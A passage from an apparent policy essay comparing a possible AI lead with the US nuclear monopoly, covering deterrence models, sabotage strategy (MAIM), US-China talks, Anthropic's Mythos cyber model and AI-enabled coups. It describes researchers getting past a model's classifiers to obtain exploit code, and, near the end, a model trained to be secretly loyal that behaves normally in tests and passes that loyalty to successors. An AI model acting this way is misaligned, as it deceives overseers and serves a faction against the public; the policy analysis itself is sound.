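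Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. After allowing for differences such as military strength, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made threats more likely to succeed. They argue that a threat works best if the state making it could take what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. A nuclear bomb cannot occupy territory, and using one would do the state enormous political damage. They do not deny that nuclear weapons deter attacks.

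Nuclear states may make harder demands than other states, which would lower their success rate, and they may often get their way without making a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this kind of selection, but no correction can account for the cases in which a government never needed to make a threat.

Matthew Kroenig came to a more favourable view of nuclear superiority in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted each pair of opponents once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals 54% of the time, and the state with fewer only 15%. He argues that both sides compete by taking risks, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater ones.

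Kroenig's sample is small, and the observations are not independent, because one side's victory usually means the other's defeat and the same two superpowers appear repeatedly. A state can also win a crisis for reasons unrelated to its warheads. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since Kroenig's compares larger arsenals with smaller ones and the other compares nuclear with non-nuclear states. Only the latter can include threats from the monopoly years. Kroenig's cases all begin after 1949 because no earlier crisis had nuclear weapons on both sides.

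### Capabilities that a holder can show

The United States could try to use the bomb as a threat because other countries had seen what it did to Hiroshima. A rival cannot disable a bomb just by knowing about it, so the holder can demonstrate the weapon and still be able to use it later.

Unlike the bomb, a secret codebreaking method cannot be used as a threat, because it loses much of its value once the other side learns of it. American codebreakers were reading several important Soviet cipher systems in the late 1940s. If the United States had threatened to go on reading Soviet messages unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin, the Soviet Union would have changed its ciphers at once. It did change them in 1948, probably after a spy, William Weisband, told it about the American success, and the codebreakers lost most of their access within months.

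Everyone knew that the United States had atomic bombs, but hardly anyone knew how many. Even Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked publicly whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred, in a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Secrecy helped the United States to bluff. In the spring of 1948, press reports such as the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948) said that it had "an adequate supply". The stockpile then held about 50 bombs at most, and a few months earlier planners had asked for 400 by 1953. But Soviet spies had passed on figures for American production of bomb material, so Stalin may have had a better idea of the total than McMahon did.

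An AI developer could show that its model is generally capable without revealing any particular weapon, for instance by publishing difficult proofs. That might impress a rival, but the rival still would not know what would happen if it refused a demand. To make the threat specific, the developer would have to reveal something about the weapon, and the rival could then start work on a counter, as the Soviet Union did when it changed its ciphers.

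### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) compares the present American lead in AI with the years from August 1945 to August 1949, but he calls the analogy imperfect. He also finds American self-restraint in the late 1940s striking.

The most important difference from AI is that having atomic bombs did not speed up the work of making more or better ones. The average yield of an American bomb rose only from about 20 kilotons in 1945 to 25 in 1949. The stockpile grew to 170 bombs because people repaired reactors, improved the chemistry and tested new designs in the Pacific in 1948. AI can already do part of the work of improving AI, so a lead in AI might widen in a way that the nuclear lead could not, if rivals' research did not speed up as much.

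AI might also be easier to use for coercion than nuclear weapons. Truman's main objection was to killing civilians by the hundred thousand, and a president might be much less reluctant to switch off a rival's power stations for a day. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for the weakness of nuclear threats would not apply to cheap robotic forces that could seize territory with few deaths. The failure of atomic diplomacy is therefore weaker evidence against AI coercion than it first appears.

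Coercion is also harder for an AI leader than it was for the United States during its nuclear monopoly. Neither the Soviet Union nor any other country had the bomb then, but Russia and China now have nuclear weapons, and rival AI developers are only months behind the leader.

A lead like this may end before institutions are ready to use it. Truman did not approve a formal policy on who could order the use of atomic bombs until September 1948, more than three years after Hiroshima. American officials were then still discussing whether to build storage for bombs in Britain, which would have saved ten days in an emergency.

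## How rivals respond to a lead that may become decisive

The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb. A rival that doubts it can catch up in time might instead attack while it still has a chance of winning. Even a leader that doesn't want to harm anyone may fail to prevent such an attack, because it cannot prove today how it will behave once nobody can stop it.

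### The commitment problem

Two states usually have a reason to settle a dispute peacefully, because war destroys things they could have divided. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was that they may disagree about who would win, and each has a reason to bluff. Another was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot commit to not using its future strength, so a declining state may prefer war now to a bad bargain later. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the classic demonstration that bargaining can fail in this way even when both sides know everything about each other.

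In a simple version, two states divide a prize worth one unit this year and another next year. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and victory would give it the whole prize in both years. It would lose c by fighting, whatever the outcome. If d is the weight it puts on next year, fighting now is worth p(1 + d) − c.

If it waits, the most the rising state can offer this year is the whole unit. Next year the declining state's chance of winning a war will be p′ and its cost c′. The rising state will then have no reason to offer more than its rival could get by fighting, which is p′ − c′, or nothing if that number is negative. The declining state therefore fights now if

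p(1 + d) − c > 1 + d·max(0, p′ − c′).

Suppose d = 1, p = 0.8, p′ = 0.1 and both costs are 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state, and waiting is worth at most 1, so it attacks. If the rising state's cost of war is also 0.1, it can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would do better than in war if the declining state got everything this year and 0.6 next year, for totals of 1.6 and 0.4. But by next year the declining state could gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state could keep the 0.6 for itself.

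If both costs are 0.9, fighting is worth only 0.7. Waiting is still worth 1, so there is no war, even though the declining state expects to get nothing next year. With these odds, war is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.6.

A nuclear war would cost far more than that in most disputes. But the model measures costs relative to the prize, so the same destruction counts for less when more is at stake. A government that expected to lose its independence might take risks it would never accept in a dispute over a border province.

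States have often let a rival rise. American presidents rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Acting on a belief

The declining state has to guess what its chances will be next year. Suppose it believes there is a probability q that its rival's lead will become decisive, which would cut p′ to 0.1, and that otherwise p′ will stay at 0.8. With both costs at 0.1, next year is worth nothing to it in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Fighting now is better if 1.5 > 1 + 0.7(1 − q), that is, when q is above about 29%. If both costs are 0.4, the threshold is 50%.

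The decision to attack depends only on what a state believes about its rival's lead, so a state may attack over a lead that would never have become decisive. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because it believed Iraq had weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

AI makes this kind of mistake more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way spies count missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. None of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident they could predict AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

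A foreign government may also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo as evidence of American state power, although a private company had made it.

Rivals may also refrain from attacking because they don't believe the lead could become decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that appears harmless. Policymakers might change their minds if the rival's best AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly, but by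 then they would have little time to try anything milder than an attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The declining state could also sabotage its rival's AI project instead of going to war or waiting. Suppose sabotage costs 0.1 and has a 90% chance of keeping p′ at 0.8. With the low costs of war from the first example, the declining state gets 1 this year and an average of 0.63 next year. Subtracting the cost of sabotage leaves 1.53, slightly more than the 1.5 it would get from war. If sabotage works only half the time, the total falls to 1.25, and war is again the better choice.

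Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that built superintelligence alone could dominate all the others if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none has much reason to attempt such a project. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

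*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible attacks that begins with spying. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the training data or hackers quietly make a model turn out worse. Because the results of training are hard to predict, the developer might blame bad luck. More serious steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the building, and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

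To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another and build large data centres far from cities. They also suggest agreements not to put data centres out of reach of attack, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Inspections could show which sites only run ordinary services. AI inspectors might report only whether a site is building a forbidden model. They intend the standoff to be temporary and to give states a reason to develop such checks.

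### Whether the threat would work

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers the case where the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. Raising each figure by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten points gives 15%. The figures also depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

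China would first have to know that a dangerous project existed. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it is computing. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American developers closely, since the developers' security is probably too weak to prevent it, but he thinks predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder than spying on it. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this view. Even with inside access, its staff could give only a rough estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving. Some dangerous discoveries, like the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, also need no new training run that a spy might notice.

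Sabotage would also have to cause a long delay. Developers have trouble protecting data centres from a determined state. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. But even a damaging attack may not delay a project by six months. After the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so hackers who interrupt a run may set them back only a few days. To cause a longer delay, a state would probably have to destroy chips or power equipment, or corrupt the model without anyone noticing. Unnoticed sabotage may slow a project, but it cannot deter anyone until the victim discovers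 it.

A successful attack that set a rival back six months would cause a delay longer than many of the measured gaps between leading developers. The attacker might then take the lead, giving its victim a strong reason to retaliate in kind. Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to accept a slowdown if China slowed down too.

Red lines are harder to draw for AI than in nuclear deterrence, where an explosion is unmistakable. The obvious candidate is fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish from people doing research with AI's help. In practice, AI-assisted research can become autonomous gradually. METR already credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, where people still direct the research. A state could also add computing power a little at a time, so that its rival never saw an obvious moment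 to act.

Delaney answers that vague lines can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A state could also show where its line is by starting with small attacks.

It is unclear whether such attacks would stay small. Governments have become used to cyberattacks, but a missile strike on American soil would be more serious. AI also contributes so much to economic and military power that the victim might see an attack on a data centre as the start of a larger war. Building data centres in remote places would save lives but would not remove that fear. Attacks severe enough to cause a long delay are therefore the most likely to start a war.

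MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Delaney notes that its supporters might want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch their projects and damage them without using missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. In principle, security could be good enough to stop criminals but not a major intelligence service. But an intelligence service that can corrupt a model can probably also copy it, and the copy would be only as safe as that service's own computers.

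### Racing ahead and Amodei's coalition

The United States could instead try to win before rivals have time to respond. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the same year that a large American lead would leave time for safety work, because the United States could give up part of the lead when it needed to. He also argued that the lead would let the United States negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

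This plan assumes that China would wait. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would not, since satellites could easily spot a huge government project and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Announcing a race also worsens the commitment problem, because the declining state learns that p′ is about to fall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would leave less time to make AI safe, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Supporters of racing can reply that holding back achieves nothing if China is racing anyway.

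In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. They would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing their supply chains, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported them. Eventually even their adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to go on competing.

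The offer to share makes the coalition's plan more attractive to outsiders than a race by one country, but the coalition would have to keep that promise later. In the first example, the declining state would need at least 0.5 next year to prefer peace, and by then the coalition would be strong enough to refuse. A coalition might keep its word more reliably than a single state if its members could restrain one another. To do that, they would have to share control of the technology, but most of the best closed models belong to American companies.

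The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2024 that the strategy amounts to a race to build something nobody knows how to control. Amodei has since called for AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* describes his proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training, and to add checkpoints that apply once a model shows specified dangerous abilities. But he still wants democracies to have a large lead, and Beijing would find it hard to tell a lead meant for safety work from one meant for domination.

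### Credible restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could keep its lead and still reassure its rivals. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even once it has the power to. They give two reasons rivals might doubt such restraint. The first is that a state's behaviour while others can resist it is a poor guide to how it will act once they cannot. The second is that leaders are replaced, and power may change those who remain in office.

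A government can make a promise publicly so that breaking it would damage its reputation. In the first example, a rising state that had promised its rival 0.5 next year would gain 0.5 by breaking its word. To deter it, the damage would have to outweigh that gain, which is half of everything at stake that year. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises by cooperating less later, which would matter less to a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

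They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible to attack rivals. One measure they list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI model should behave. Delaney describes a strong version, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. China would need some way to check that the American military was using that model. The United States would have to accept an AI that could disobey the US government, and Delaney doubts that it would agree to such a strict limit.

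Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent war, because a rival that fears ruin has to believe three things: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals' independence. Suppose Beijing gives these probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. Multiplied together, they give about 34%, which is above the 29% threshold for war in the earlier example. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 60%, the result would be about 25%, and Beijing would wait.

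Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." They are probably right that states cannot trust each other completely, but states have sometimes limited themselves to reassure a rival. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. Restraint can only reassure a rival that can see it. Truman was genuinely reluctant to use the bomb again, but he expressed much of that reluctance in private, where it could do little to reassure Stalin.

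### An agreed halt

A joint halt would remove the lead that rivals fear. Whether each state would do better to carry on while the other stopped, as critics usually argue, depends on how bad the leaders think a loss of control would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show this with game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm from losing control at C, which can be greater than 1, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

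In a simplified version, two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. These assumptions give each state the following payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when C is above about 2.3. If the rival races, the state always does better by racing, because pausing would not reduce its risk of catastrophe. So when C is low, both states race, although both would prefer a joint pause. When C is high, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

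In the full model, a cautious state has some chance of finishing first even against a reckless one. When C is high enough, both states therefore pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the follower races to overtake it. A halt is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be confident of winning.

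The result depends heavily on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction in such surveys are often around 5%, but many researchers put a higher probability on other disasters. With a risk of 5%, a joint pause in the simplified version would be stable only if C were above 9.

Leaders act on their own estimate of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. In one poll they cite, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned polling on the question and campaigns for a prohibition. Some people in the industry are worried too. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine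 humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. But polls of Americans are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump said the same month that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid, and that without verification each side would carry on in secret. Verification matters most when each state would stop if it could be sure that the other had. MAIM's threat of sabotage might help by making cheating risky, so MAIM and a halt could support each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make a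 halt harder to police every year.

### Whether China is racing

The case for the United States racing to build superintelligence depends partly on China racing too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public evidence that China is doing so. China does not show the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and its leaders do not talk as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of this race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors work for technology companies that would benefit from looser regulation.

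Chinese companies have also published the weights of their best models, which a government seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to allow. There is no sign in China of a silence like the one in physics journals that alerted Georgy Flerov to the American bomb project. A secret project could still exist alongside the public ones, but it would have to compete with them for scarce chips.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. That shows the company's ambition, but not necessarily the state's. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, but an army can want faster decisions without seeking world domination. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical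 than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

Chinese officials do take some of the dangers seriously. According to The Indian Express, version 3.0 of a safety framework from a Chinese standards committee lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. The framework is guidance and gives outsiders no legal right to monitor training. But it suggests that Chinese experts see real harm in losing control, which is the condition for a halt in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

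A country's intentions can change in response to what its rival does. If Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States was racing for a decisive advantage, they might start racing too, and American hawks who had said China was racing would then be right.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent wanted shared procedures for uncontrollable AI agents and for cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups. These dangers threaten both governments, so they were easier to discuss than the American lead.

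Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange would come by the end of November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

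Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

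Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without one. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

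On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

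None of these agreements limits how far ahead either country can get. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the understanding on human control will not affect competition for AI supremacy, that American laboratories need to keep their lead, and that Washington is tightening its limits on chips. Chinese officials who feared a decisive American advantage in October would have had little reason to be less worried by December.

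The incident channel could still prevent a war from starting by mistake. If a large American data centre failed without explanation during a crisis, officials in Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible. They could not quickly check the answer, but Beijing would at least have a chance to deny responsibility before Washington retaliated.

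## When the holder is a company, a small group or the AI itself

The American government paid for the atomic bomb and owned the plants that made it, but private companies have built the most capable AI systems, mostly with private money. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI data centres. The Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion. The comparison is rough, since Amazon's spending includes warehouses, but no defence ministry is known to spend nearly as much on AI as these companies.

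A company can also develop a military capability without intending to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees skill at cyberattack as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. The developer then has the skill first, because it uses and tests a model before anyone else can. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that also found the attack on HAWK.

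### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026 to look for flaws in open-source software, according to a May version of its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It announced the model on 7 April, five to nine weeks later.

By then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

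An attacker also needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

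The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets.

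An intelligence service with such a model would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair it before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's own announcements give these dates for access:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the restricted models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations |
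| 2 June | Mythos Preview: expansion to about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5: a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Mythos 5: no customers, after a US government order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: a set of American organisations that the government had approved |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1: security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

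Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check its conversations and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

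A company can therefore sell a model to the public while keeping its most dangerous abilities for approved customers. But the separation depends on the classifiers. A "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks, would give Fable's users much of what Mythos offers. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June, although Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

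### How soon others matched it

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By some measures, OpenAI already had one. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step simulation in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

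Epoch AI explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received in April was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. That advantage did not last long either. The open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, also finished such a simulation once. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had scored 61% on a test of complete attacks, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview, though the tasks were not identical.

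Mythos 5.2 also costs less than a third as much per unit of text as Mythos Preview did in April. Anthropic's head start gave defenders at most a few months to repair their software, and repairs were slow.

### Flaws found faster than fixed

By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

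By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 fixes. The share fixed had doubled to about 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unfixed had nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure for fixes, counting only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September. Anthropic's critics have reason to complain that the ledger and the dashboard do not match. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so the public numbers understate what the project has achieved.

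Some of the findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge its claims.

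The backlog also has military value, because until the flaws are fixed, a company that collects them for repair holds much the same thing as a state that collects them for attacks. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those to the people able to fix them. That leaves up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws that those people may not know about. Some are duplicates and many are minor, but a foreign intelligence service would still want the list.

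### What a company lacks

A spy agency can break into foreign computers with its government's permission and protection, but an American company that did so would be committing a crime, and its staff could go to prison. A company also has no territory, so its data centres depend on some country's land and power grid, and that country's government can arrest its directors or freeze its bank accounts.

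Companies have sometimes had armies. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and ruled much of India. But it held its powers under a British charter, and in 1858 Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown.

A company with a model like Mythos could do a lot of damage, but it would still be far from having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It would have to turn its software into armed force to dominate anyone, and its government would probably notice. That government is also the most likely to benefit from the company's lead, if it can get control of the technology.

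### What a government can do to a company

Two disputes in 2026 tested the American government's power over Anthropic. In February the Defense Department demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. In the end President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

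The second dispute was over the export order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos for everyone the same evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, gave no details of the danger and applied even to the company's foreign employees.

Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials by 7 April, and the government helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The government shut Fable down after Amazon reported that its researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tried could write the same code, including one of its own small, cheap models. Anthropic had an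 obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the government shut down a leading model over something attackers could already do with other tools.

Anthropic got the order lifted after 18 days. It had trained a new classifier to block the technique and promised officials earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners.

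The government found it much easier to stop a company's model than to make the company provide it on the government's terms. One letter shut off Fable and Mythos within hours. In February, the Defense Department failed to get the contract it wanted despite heavy pressure, and it chose to do without. American law also limits outright seizure. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so.

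A government that seized a model would still need engineers to run and improve it, and some of them might resign. If the developer had trained the model to refuse certain orders, the government would have to retrain it. These obstacles would probably shrink in a major war, when courts and employees tend to be more cooperative. Early access may make seizure unnecessary. An agency that tests a model before its release learns what the model can do at about the same time as the company's customers, or sooner, and can start repairing its own systems or planning to attack someone else's.

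### How a small group could seize power

Taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners had tanks in Moscow, but a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for this cooperation. They assume that AI systems will become able to replace soldiers and officials, as well as the hackers, planners and weapons designers who might help a plot. They also assume that governments and companies will let AI do this work because those that refuse will fall behind, and that developers can make an AI reliably obey whomever they choose.

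The most overt route to a coup would be to make AI systems loyal to one leader. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could order military robots to suppress protests, and no soldier would have to agree. A second route would be for someone at an AI company to train a model to be secretly loyal to them, behaving normally in tests but serving them when it mattered. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and it might end up in AI systems used by the armed forces, the police and the civil service.

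The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control a model that is far better than anyone else's and use thousands of copies of it to plan a takeover and develop the means to carry it out. This could begin inside a company before the public knew the model existed.

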